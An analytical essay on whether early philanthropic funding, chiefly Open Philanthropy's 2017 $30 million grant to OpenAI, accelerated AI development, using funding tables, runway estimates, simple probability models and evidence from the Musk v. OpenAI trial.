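# Counterfactual attribution of AI acceleration to philanthropic grants

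## The early money and what it means to say it sped AI up

Several of the companies that now lead AI development, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took money in their first years from philanthropists who worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Critics say that this early money sped up the race to build advanced AI and left less time to make it safe. Defenders reply that the labs would have raised the money elsewhere, or that influence over the labs was worth a little extra speed. The dispute depends on what would have happened if the philanthropists had kept their money, and it is hard to say anything reliable about that.

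### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The grant with the fullest public record dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker that advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The money was to be paid in three yearly installments of $10 million as general support, which OpenAI could spend on any part of its work. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member.

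Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for the grant after OpenAI staff had reviewed the text. It expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, "rather than simply from contributing funding toward OpenAI's work". It thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but its main reason for the grant was the chance to help shape how OpenAI approached safety and governance. OpenAI and DeepMind were the only two industry groups it could confidently say were openly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution), pushing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It wanted to be close to one of them. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years or so, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked on risk alone.

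According to the same page, OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the broader proposal. The resulting grant therefore had fewer restrictions than the one OpenAI first raised, and could speed up AI more directly. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and "high-quality basic research", which could easily speed up a lab's work.

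Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers usually treat these relationships as a conflict of interest, but they also complicate attribution because they came before the grant. Without the $30 million grant, Karnofsky would still have lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, so he might still have had some of his influence on the lab.

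Open Philanthropy's questions for its later reviews covered changes in OpenAI's activities, OpenAI's standing among leading research groups, and how far the leaders of the two organizations agreed. None concerned the pace of AI development, and the page contains no estimate of how fast OpenAI would move with or without the money.

The grantmaker began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, three months after the grant (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving to signal that it now advises many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Older documents and recent news stories therefore use different names for it, and some attribute the grant to Moskovitz and Tuna.

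### The other early money

Elon Musk was OpenAI's main funder at the start. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. The money was a gift, although Ortutay writes that Musk "invested" it. OpenAI was a non-profit, and its lawyer questioned Musk in court about the tax deductions he took for his donations. The 2017 grant bought no shares either, and Forbes India reported that neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI.

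Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in DeepMind even earlier, before Google bought it in 2014. The doc.surf encyclopedia entry *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a board member and an investor in the Series A, a company's first large round of outside investment. The speaker's biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* calls him a former investor director of DeepMind. Neither source gives the amount he invested, so the investment belongs on the list without a figure.

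Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff, raised $124 million in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic (2021) named Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other participants. The $124 million is the total from all investors, though people sometimes attribute it to Moskovitz alone, and the announcement does not break it down. Forbes India put the value of Moskovitz's stake at about $500 million in November 2025, but little can be inferred from that about what he paid. Tallinn put an estimated $60 million into Anthropic over two rounds, according to Forbes figures in CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* cautions that he has not disclosed his exact stake.

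The largest item was the $500 million that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and its sister firm Alameda paid for Anthropic shares. The American Bankruptcy Institute dates the purchase to 2021, as does Bitcoinist's *FTX Offloads Anthropic Shares In $450 Million Sale*. But Anthropic said Bankman-Fried led its second funding round, and Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* dates that $580 million round to April 2022. FTX may have paid some months before the round was announced.

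Bitcoinist says FTX's $500 million bought 8% of Anthropic. At the $3 billion valuation Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, it would have bought a sixth or a seventh. The 8% is probably the stake that remained by early 2024, after Anthropic had issued new shares to later investors.

FTX also fits the label "philanthropic" awkwardly, because its money came from a trading business. It belongs on the list partly because Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The other reason is that individuals, some of them linked to that movement, dominated Anthropic's early funding rounds until venture-capital firms arrived in 2023, as Singh notes.

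| Date | From and to | Amount | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Tallinn to DeepMind | No figure given | Investment | doc.surf |
| December 2015 to May 2017 | Musk to OpenAI | About $38 million | Donations | Ortutay |
| March 2017 | Good Ventures to OpenAI, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $30 million over three years | Grant, with a board seat | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others to Anthropic | $124 million for the whole round | Investment | Anthropic |
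| 2021 or early 2022 | FTX and Alameda to Anthropic | $500 million | Investment, resold in 2024 | Bitcoinist |

Only $68 million of this was given away. The rest bought shares, which could be resold. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. Two-thirds went for $880 million, with an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund as the largest buyer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*, and the remainder went for about $452 million. Bitcoinist puts the two sales together at about $1.3 billion. That money went to the estate, not Anthropic, so a count of what the lab had to spend should include the original $500 million but not the resale.

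Whether the money was a gift or an investment affects who else might have provided it. A gift to a non-profit offers no financial return, so the likely substitutes are other donors, while shares in a promising company can attract anyone who hopes to profit, whatever they think about AI risk.

### Counterfactual impact, acceleration and replacement

Suppose a man is travelling to a wedding in another city, and a neighbour drives him to the railway station. Without the lift, he would have caught a bus and reached the station twenty minutes later. The *counterfactual impact* of the lift is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Measured at the station, that is twenty minutes, even though the neighbour did all of the driving. The *replacement* is whatever would have filled the gap, in this case the bus. For a lab, it might be another donor's money, other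 people, or a different organisation doing the same work.

*Acceleration* is how much earlier AI reached a stated level of capability than it otherwise would have, measured in days, months or years. The level has to be stated because the time gained can differ from one milestone to the next. A man travelling to a wedding might reach the station twenty minutes earlier by car than by bus. If he would have caught the same train either way, he reaches the wedding no earlier. If the bus would have made him miss that train, and the next one leaves an hour later, he reaches the wedding an hour earlier.

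The estimated speed-up also depends on what the counterfactual removes. Removing only the 2017 grant leaves Open Philanthropy in place, with its advisers inside OpenAI and its other spending on AI safety, while removing the funder altogether takes those away too. Neither counterfactual is wrong, but an estimate of one cannot settle an argument about the other. When several funders are involved, their separately estimated effects need not add up to their combined effect, which is why people have devised rules for sharing credit.

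Whether Tallinn's investments sped AI up depends largely on whether they replaced money from other investors, which was his stated aim. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. If he succeeded completely, DeepMind and Anthropic ended up with about as much money as they would have had anyway, and his investments changed only who owned the shares. If no other investors were waiting, the labs had more to spend because of him. He can't easily claim that he only displaced other money when the subject is speed, and that he added money when the subject is helping a safety-minded company to exist. Any money he did displace also went somewhere else, possibly to a rival lab.

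Tallinn has been fairly open about the tension. He told Semafor that his original plan had failed. He also told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by CzechCrunch, that a safety-focused company was great to have but was also "proliferation", meaning a further spread of the technology he fears.

### Three links between a grant and faster AI

"This grant accelerated AI" sounds like one claim. It is at least three:

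1. The grant changed the lab's resources.
2. The change in resources changed the lab's progress.
3. The change in the lab's progress changed the progress of the field.

As a rough formula, the acceleration of the field is

A = R × p × s

where R is the lab's extra resources once replacement has been subtracted, p is the progress the lab gains from each extra dollar, and s is how far the field moves forward for each month that the lab does. Take some invented numbers. A lab receives $30 million, but other donors would have supplied $20 million of it, so R is $10 million. Each extra million brings the lab's work forward by a fifth of a month, two months in all. If the field gains a tenth of what the lab gains, A is about six days. If the field gains everything the lab gains, A is two months. Two people could agree on every fact about what the lab did with its money and still be a factor of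 ten apart.

If any of the three terms is zero, the product is zero. The formula assumes that small changes have proportionate effects, which they sometimes don't. Ten million dollars may keep a lab from closing, in which case all of the lab's later work depends on that money, or it may sit unspent.

The first link fails if other money would have fully replaced the grant. It can be stronger than the size of the grant suggests if the grant reassures other donors and they give too, or weaker if they see the gap filled and stay away. A grant can also help a lab attract staff. Open Philanthropy hoped that its involvement would make safety-focused research more respectable and a better career. Anyone who joined OpenAI for that reason was a resource that the $30 million figure leaves out. For OpenAI, the first link depends on what the lab would have done in 2017 without the grant.

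More money may not speed up a lab that lacks good ideas or the right people, and a grant can even slow a lab down. If Karnofsky had persuaded OpenAI to move engineers from building larger models to alignment research or policy analysis, the grant would have slowed the lab's progress while raising its budget. His support for basic research tended to speed progress up. The terms of the grant don't show which effect was larger.

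The third link depends on what other labs do. If a lab publishes its methods or shows that a product sells, its competitors can follow within months and share the gain. Secrecy weakens the effect, and so does hiring researchers who would have made the same discoveries at Google. OpenAI and its new funder, Open Philanthropy, already differed on a closely related point in 2017. OpenAI had stressed at its launch the importance of distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some major breakthroughs secure. Here too the effect can be negative, for instance if a leading lab persuades its rivals to hold back a dangerous system.

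Because the terms multiply, a single negative link is enough to reverse the result. A $30 million grant could enlarge a lab's budget but shift its staff towards safety, slowing the lab's technical progress and delaying the whole field. The same grant with a less persuasive board member could have sped the field up, so the amount alone doesn't show which way the effect went.

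## Comparing the early money with the later billions

The simplest way to judge how much a grant mattered is to divide it by total spending. By this method, a grant that paid for a fifth of a lab's work gets a fifth of the credit or blame. For the 2017 grant to OpenAI, the result could vary widely because there are several totals to divide by.

### Which total to divide by

The narrowest sensible total is what donors gave OpenAI as a non-profit. In a December 2024 statement about its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) put this at $137 million in cash. The contributions in its tax filings for 2016 to 2019, listed on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, add up to slightly less, at $130.5 million. The $30 million grant was between a fifth and a quarter of either total, and with Musk's $38 million it made up about half.

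The same statement also lists computing credits and discounts given to OpenAI, worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. Counting these at face value reduces the grant's share to about an eighth.

Pledges are a worse guide. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments when it launched in 2015, a figure Musk had pressed for in an email because $100 million would sound hopeless (OpenAI, 2024). Most of the billion never arrived. Dividing the grant by that figure in 2017 would have given 3% of OpenAI's funding, about a seventh of the grant's real share of the cash. Musk's account of his own gifts has also been unreliable. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he put them at $100 million in a 2023 post on X.

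Investors soon put in far more than this early money. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, which raised a little over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft eventually invested a total of $13 billion, as Altman testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists later rounds of $6.6 billion in October 2024, $40 billion in March 2025 and $122 billion in March 2026.

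OpenAI (2026) describes the $122 billion as "committed capital", and some of it may never arrive. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI has since sought more from investors and completed the first $11 billion of that round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

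The widest total in common use is the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies, which is their spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts five companies and gives a total of up to $828 billion. The four companies in Fitzgerald's total spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or $30 million about every 19 minutes.

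| Total | Amount | $30 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash donations to OpenAI as a non-profit | $137 million | 22% |
| The same, plus computing credits and discounts | At least $239 million | At most 13% |
| Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1 billion | 3% |
| OpenAI's March 2026 funding round | $122 billion | 0.025% |
| 2026 capital spending of four technology companies | $720–740 billion | 0.004% |

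The top share is more than 5,000 times the bottom one. The arithmetic is right in every row, but the totals cover different things. Donations to OpenAI paid for one lab's research, while the capital spending pays for a whole industry, including data centres for ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

Adding the other early money barely changes the bottom row. Musk's gifts, the 2017 grant, Anthropic's first round and FTX's $500 million come to about $690 million, less than 0.1% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

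### The case for a small share and for a large one

People who think the grant mattered little point to the later investments at the bottom of the table. These are thousands of times larger, and the companies that made them wanted profits, customers and a place in a promising market. Those companies would probably have put money into AI through OpenAI or another lab, whatever a foundation did in 2017.

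OpenAI's leaders have made part of this argument themselves. The company says it realized it needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and in 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take around $10 billion. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman testified that he and co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors after Musk stopped giving, which was nowhere near enough. This evidence is somewhat weaker because OpenAI was defending its decision to create a for-profit arm. Musk's lawyer replied that Stanford had raised $3 billion as a non-profit. Still, it's hard to believe donors would have supplied $122 billion.

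The argument for crediting donations with a large share of the acceleration is that they paid for the staff, early results and reputation that attracted Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. If the lab had closed in 2018, Microsoft would have had to find another investment.

OpenAI came close to running out of money. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it was comfortable with its share of the lab's funding because OpenAI had other significant sources. Later that year, the founders fell out over who would control a for-profit company, and Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million. Altman told the court that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash" (quoted in The Verge, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, 2026). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and operations in the meantime.

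The tax filings broadly support Altman. OpenAI ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million and spent an average of $4.3 million a month in 2018, so it had enough for less than two months. *Schedule O*, a supplement to its 2018 tax return, also records a $20 million gift that a donor pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. With that gift included, OpenAI had enough for about six months.

OpenAI did not name the donor in the supplement. The amount equals the last two installments of Open Philanthropy's grant, but this may be a coincidence, since only one of them was due in 2018. If Good Ventures paid both that year, the grant supplied 40% of the contributions OpenAI received in 2018.

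Musk makes the same kind of argument for his own money. "Without me, it would not exist," he told the court, though he was also counting his ideas and reputation. An expert witness on his side gave seed donations more weight than later ones for a similar reason. But Hoffman and Good Ventures could each say they kept the lab alive too, and three donors cannot each have a share close to 100%.

### Average and marginal effects

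Dividing a grant by total funding gives its share of the *average* effect, which assumes that every dollar bought the same amount of progress. Counterfactual impact depends on the *marginal* effect, the difference made by adding a particular sum to the rest. For the 2017 grant, the relevant comparison is between what OpenAI did with $137 million and what it would have done with $107 million if nobody had replaced the missing $30 million.

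Research funding usually has diminishing returns. A lab that cuts its budget by 22% will drop its least promising projects first, so it should lose less than 22% of its progress. By the same reasoning, $30 million does more for a small lab than for a large one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of a lab's money buys the same amount of progress. Going from $107 million to $137 million is a bit more than a third of a doubling, while adding $30 million to $122 billion is about 1/2,800 of one. The early $30 million would then have bought roughly a thousand times as much progress as the same sum added to the 2026 round. This is a good reason not to use the bottom rows of the table to measure what the grant did for OpenAI in 2017.

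Diminishing returns may not hold, however, when a lab has to reach some threshold before it runs out of money. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million, and one ball in a hundred is a winner, representing a model impressive enough to attract large investors. A lab with $107 million has a 66% chance of drawing at least one winner, and another $30 million raises that chance to 75%.

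On those invented odds, the grant would most likely have changed nothing, because the lab would have succeeded without it or failed even with it. But there was a 9% chance that the lab succeeded only because of the grant. If the lab had access to $1 billion from other donors, the extra 30 draws would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point to its chance of success.

Another participant, who had been on the board of an AI lab called Vicarious, thought the urn was a bad analogy. Investors had kept funding Vicarious because they liked its story and saw smaller milestones along the way. To survive, OpenAI would have needed a result good enough to raise perhaps $30 million at some valuation, which is much easier than persuading Microsoft to invest $1 billion. OpenAI's history fits this fairly well, since its for-profit arm raised its first $100 million before Microsoft's investment.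 The participant also suggested that OpenAI could have called on its original $1 billion in pledges, but that seems much less certain because Musk, their main backer, had stopped paying.

### Months of runway

A more useful measure is how long the grant could keep the lab going:

runway bought = grant ÷ monthly spending

Dividing the grant by the lab's monthly spending at the time gives an answer in months, the same unit as acceleration. The spending figures come from OpenAI's tax filings.

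| Year | OpenAI's expenses | Average per month | Runway from $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $2.4 million | 12.6 months |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $4.3 million | 7.0 months |

Since the grant was due in yearly installments, the best single figure lies between these. The first $10 million covered 4.2 months at the 2017 rate, and the second covered 2.3 months at the 2018 rate. If spending in 2019 was at least as high as in 2018, the third covered at most 2.3 months, for a total of just under nine months. The 2019 filing is unsuitable for this estimate because most of the work had moved to the for-profit arm. It shows expenses of only $3.3 million, which would imply that the grant covered nine years.

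The same $30 million would cover about six hours of OpenAI's losses at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The company's adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, according to CNBC figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Runway also depends on what a lab is willing to cut. OpenAI's salaries fell slightly, from $14.6 million in 2017 to $13.2 million in 2018, while its other costs rose from $14 million to $38 million. Much of that increase probably went to computing. If money had run short, OpenAI could have cut computing and kept its staff, and $30 million would have paid salaries at the 2018 level for more than two years. Research would have slowed, but OpenAI would still have had a team to show investors.

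### From runway to delay

Nine months of runway equals nine months of acceleration only in the rather odd case where nobody else would have given anything and OpenAI would have stopped work for nine months, kept its staff and then carried on where it left off.

If other donors had replaced part of the grant, the delay to OpenAI's own work would have been shorter. Hoffman's help after Musk stopped paying shows that replacement was possible, but it had limits. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge, and that figure appears to include $20 million that a donor had already promised in 2017. OpenAI had probably already asked most of the obvious donors, so it couldn't count on them to replace another $10 million a year.

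The direct delay would therefore have been at most nine months, provided that OpenAI survived the gap. But OpenAI paid John Schulman, one of its senior researchers, more than $540,000 in 2018, and Tesla had already hired Andrej Karpathy away. Researchers with offers like that would not have waited nine months to be paid. Once they had left, even a generous new donor might not have been able to rebuild the lab. The loss would then have been everything OpenAI went on to do, minus whatever its former staff would have achieved elsewhere.

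The grant could instead have delayed the much larger sums that followed. One participant in the forum discussion, who had gone back through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought that a shorter runway would most likely have pushed OpenAI to create its for-profit arm and seek investors sooner.

The grant's effect would be larger if it also attracted money from other donors, which is called crowding in. Besides Good Ventures, OpenAI's major donors in 2018 included Hoffman's foundation, Gabe Newell of the video game company Valve, Amazon Web Services and Bankman-Fried's Alameda Research. Suppose Open Philanthropy's endorsement had persuaded these donors to give $15 million more than they otherwise would have. The grant would then have brought in $45 million, enough for ten and a half months at OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, rather than the seven months covered by $30 million alone.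 The list of donors doesn't show whether anyone gave for that reason, but economists have measured how much other kinds of grants attract or displace money.

### Scale and cause

Comparing the amounts can rule out claims about direct purchasing power. Thirty million dollars could not have paid for a noticeable part of the data centres that companies are building in 2026. The claim that the grant sped AI up by years therefore depends on larger indirect effects, such as keeping OpenAI running or attracting people and investors who would otherwise have stayed away.

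But a tiny ratio is no evidence against that argument, because the early money may have helped to create the later money. In a December 2024 statement, OpenAI credited its own progress with some of the competition in the field. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is even partly right, some of the $740 billion exists because OpenAI succeeded. If the four companies would have planned to spend only $400 billion in 2026 without the grant, its $30 million would be 0.0075% of that total, compared with 0.004% of the $740 billion they did plan. The grant's share would have fallen by almost half because the grant had caused $340 billion of extra spending.

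## Reconstructing what OpenAI would have done without the 2017 grant

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, doubts that it sped up AI at all. He gave his reasons in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Karnofsky's board seat. Some copies of the thread omit his name, but the same comments appear on his user page. He was both the participant who had gone back through messages from 2016 and the one who had sat on the board of Vicarious.

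### Moskovitz's account

Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have created a for-profit arm and raised a funding round earlier, but that its other first donors might also have promised more. He recalled that Altman invited Open Philanthropy to take part and made clear that he wouldn't mind a refusal, which people who badly need the money don't usually do.

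If Moskovitz is right about the for-profit arm, the grant may have slowed OpenAI down. In April 2018 Altman wanted to move on a first investment round within four to six weeks, but OpenAI didn't announce one until March 2019. If OpenAI without the grant had kept to his timetable and raised the same $100 million by June 2018, it would have had the investors' money nine months sooner. Even without the grant, which had paid at most $30 million by then, it would have been at least $70 million better off for those nine months. On these assumptions, the grant sped up whatever OpenAI achieved in 2017 and delayed what it achieved in 2019. Moskovitz said he hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating", though he gave no estimate.

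His 0% is safe but not very informative. OpenAI launched in December 2015, more than a year before the grant, so it clearly didn't need the grant to start. The dispute is about whether it would have lasted without the grant and how fast it would have moved. The messages he reread also date from 2016, the year before Musk stopped paying. People at OpenAI may well have felt comfortable then, but they couldn't have described a cash shortage that began in late 2017.

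Moskovitz also has an interest in the answer, since critics blame him for the grant. Karnofsky, the other person he consulted, recommended it. So their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two outsiders would be.

### The urn and the bridging round

The commenter who replied to Moskovitz worried that OpenAI, once started, might have run out of money before it produced a result striking enough to win over an investor like Microsoft. Creating a for-profit arm early might not have helped, because OpenAI would then have had to compete for investors with many other AI start-ups. The commenter also pointed out that when an expensive experiment disappoints, researchers have to choose between adjusting it and giving up. If they are short of cash, they may abandon an approach that was about to work.

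The commenter's urn, in which each $1 million buys one draw with a 1% chance of success, turns this worry into arithmetic. The chance that *n* draws all fail is 0.99ⁿ. If a lab can already pay for *m* draws, another 30 raise its chance of at least one success by

0.99ᵐ × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

The first factor is the chance that the lab still needs a success after its other draws. The second is the chance, about 26%, that the extra 30 draws produce one.

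| Other money | Chance of success without the $30 million | With it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The gain shrinks as other money grows, but it depends less than one might expect on the invented 1% odds per draw. With $100 million of other money and odds of one in a thousand, the grant adds 2.7 points. With odds of one in ten it adds almost nothing, because the lab would nearly always have succeeded without it. The gain peaks at 9.6 points, when the odds are a little under 1%, so the commenter happened to pick close to the most favourable number for the argument. If OpenAI could have raised $100 million elsewhere, no choice of odds makes the grant decisive in more than about one case in ten.

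Moskovitz objected that OpenAI could have survived on a bridging round, a modest investment to keep it going until its next large one. He said he had seen many machine-learning companies raise money without much trouble. The commenter answered that only frontier research was so unpredictable, unlike the work of companies applying known methods. But Vicarious, Moskovitz's example, was a pure research lab for most of its life.

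The urn model can include his objection too. Suppose that one ball in 20 is silver and represents a result good enough to raise $30 million. The chance of drawing no silver balls in 100 draws is about 0.6%. In every other case, the lab could replace the grant with a bridging round and buy the same 30 draws, so the grant would be indispensable less than 1% of the time.

Both versions, though, assume that all the money was available from the start. OpenAI had to pay its staff every month, and a lab that will eventually raise $100 million can still run out of cash before most of it arrives.

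### OpenAI's money from 2015 to 2019

Musk had promised to back the $1 billion in pledges that Moskovitz thought OpenAI could have called on. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote in November 2015, in a message collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years, so the small early payments didn't breach the pledge. But Musk had stopped giving by the autumn of 2017, when OpenAI needed more.

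The quarrel began over computing power. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research lead, told Musk that the lab needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, within a month or two. In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. The next day Musk and Brockman discussed whether a non-profit was still the right structure, and Brockman soon proposed a for-profit company from 2018. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). He had a company registered for the purpose in September, but the talks collapsed five days later over who would control it.

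These dates weaken the case for Moskovitz's main alternative. OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company only four months after the grant, and they were thinking about years of computing costs. A grant of $10 million a year was far too small to change their thinking, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion without it. They stopped in September because they couldn't agree with Musk. The grant could therefore have delayed the for-profit arm only between the autumn of 2017 and March 2019.

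There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy tried to delay OpenAI's move to for-profit. On 22 September, two days after the talks collapsed, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with the lab, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. She wrote that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed to it. Altman had mentioned $100 million, though it isn't clear whether this meant Karnofsky's money or donations in general.

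That email is the best contemporary support for the idea that the grantmaker held commercialisation back. But it is third-hand, since Karnofsky's view reached Musk through Altman and then Zilis. Altman wanted the non-profit to continue and may have made its prospects sound better than they were. OpenAI raised less than $50 million from all its donors in 2018, so nobody gave it $100 million that year.

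Karnofsky's board seat did not prevent the creation of a for-profit arm either. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four board members: Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that the remaining board then approved the for-profit arm. If Karnofsky had objected in September, he had either changed his mind by the time of the approval or failed to persuade the others.

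#### When Musk stopped paying

Musk's withdrawal is the closest real case to OpenAI going without the 2017 grant, because it shows what OpenAI did when it lost a large donor. The Verge, citing a 2023 Semafor report, wrote that Musk went back on promised funding and that OpenAI then turned to corporate backers. This would fit Moskovitz's theory that a poorer lab goes commercial sooner, but the for-profit talks had started before the money stopped, and Musk used the money as leverage in them. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, wrote that funding would be "on pause" until the founders settled on a path, according to AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*, which relays live coverage of the trial.

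OpenAI was then in a weaker position than Moskovitz's account suggests. It had $7.1 million left at the end of 2017, less than the grant's first $10 million installment. If that installment arrived in 2017, as seems likely, OpenAI would have run out of money in late November without it, assuming the same spending. Its managers would surely have foreseen this and cut back on computing or asked Hoffman for more help, but they would have had to do so within weeks of losing their largest donor.

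Brockman's private notes from that November are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. He wrote that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". But the line follows the words "statement must be", so Brockman may have been drafting something to tell Musk. It also fits badly with Sutskever's request for thousands of GPUs four months earlier. OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to rebut Musk's selective quotations, but OpenAI, like Musk, was choosing its excerpts for a lawsuit.

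The same notes contain the best evidence on whether the other early donors would have given more. Musk complained to Brockman that he had supplied 70% of the cash, and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website hadn't contributed. If the 70% figure was right, everyone else had given about $16 million at most. Open Philanthropy's first installment was probably $10 million of that. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he had given $3.75 million. That leaves very little from the other founding donors, so it is hard to believe they were ready to replace the grant in early 2017.

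Donors other than Musk eventually gave over $90 million, according to OpenAI, so more than $70 million of it must have come after his complaint. Excluding the last $20 million of the grant, that leaves over $50 million. Musk had been giving $20 million a year, twice Open Philanthropy's annual installment, and OpenAI survived the loss. But it still had the grant, and Musk kept paying rent on its offices until 2020. His withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI could manage without his quarterly gifts, but much weaker evidence that it could have managed without the grant as well.

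#### Investors in 2018

The emails give more support to Moskovitz's argument about bridging rounds. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he had been talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". OpenAI considered raising money by selling digital tokens to the public, then dropped the idea. By March, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. Altman expected the first round to come largely from Hoffman, who did lead it, together with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla.

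So investors were interested about a year before OpenAI announced the round. At that time, OpenAI's most striking recent result was the one-on-one Dota win, which it could probably have achieved without the grant. Sutskever had predicted the win in June 2017, and in July Musk was still telling Brockman to do whatever was necessary about GPUs. The investors' interest might not have led to investment, and Brockman and Altman, who reported it, both wanted to convince Musk that OpenAI had a future. But their reports make it hard to argue that OpenAI needed a breakthrough big enough to attract Microsoft before anyone would invest.

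By the end of 2018, donations probably no longer determined how long OpenAI could keep operating. In December, Altman told Musk that the lab should have enough money for about two more years, "even with aggressive growth". But the non-profit had spent slightly more than it raised that year, which would have left it with five or six million dollars, little more than a month's spending. Altman was almost certainly counting money that investors had already promised.

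### Looking for traces of each alternative

Historians and political scientists use a method called process tracing for single cases like this one. They write down the rival explanations, work out what evidence each would have left behind if it were true, and then look for that evidence. Some evidence can sink an explanation by its absence. If a man robbed a bank in Leeds, he must at least have been in Leeds that day, and this kind of check is known as a hoop test. Other evidence comes close to proof, such as the stolen banknotes in his flat, and researchers call that a smoking gun. Most evidence is weaker than either and only shifts the odds:

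new odds = old odds × (chance of the trace if A is true ÷ chance of the trace if B is true)

Zilis's email about Karnofsky can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose there was a 60% chance of finding something like it if Open Philanthropy was holding back the for-profit arm, and a 20% chance if it had no effect. Finding the email then triples the odds that Open Philanthropy was holding it back. Someone who started with odds of one to four, or 20%, would move to three to four, or about 43%.

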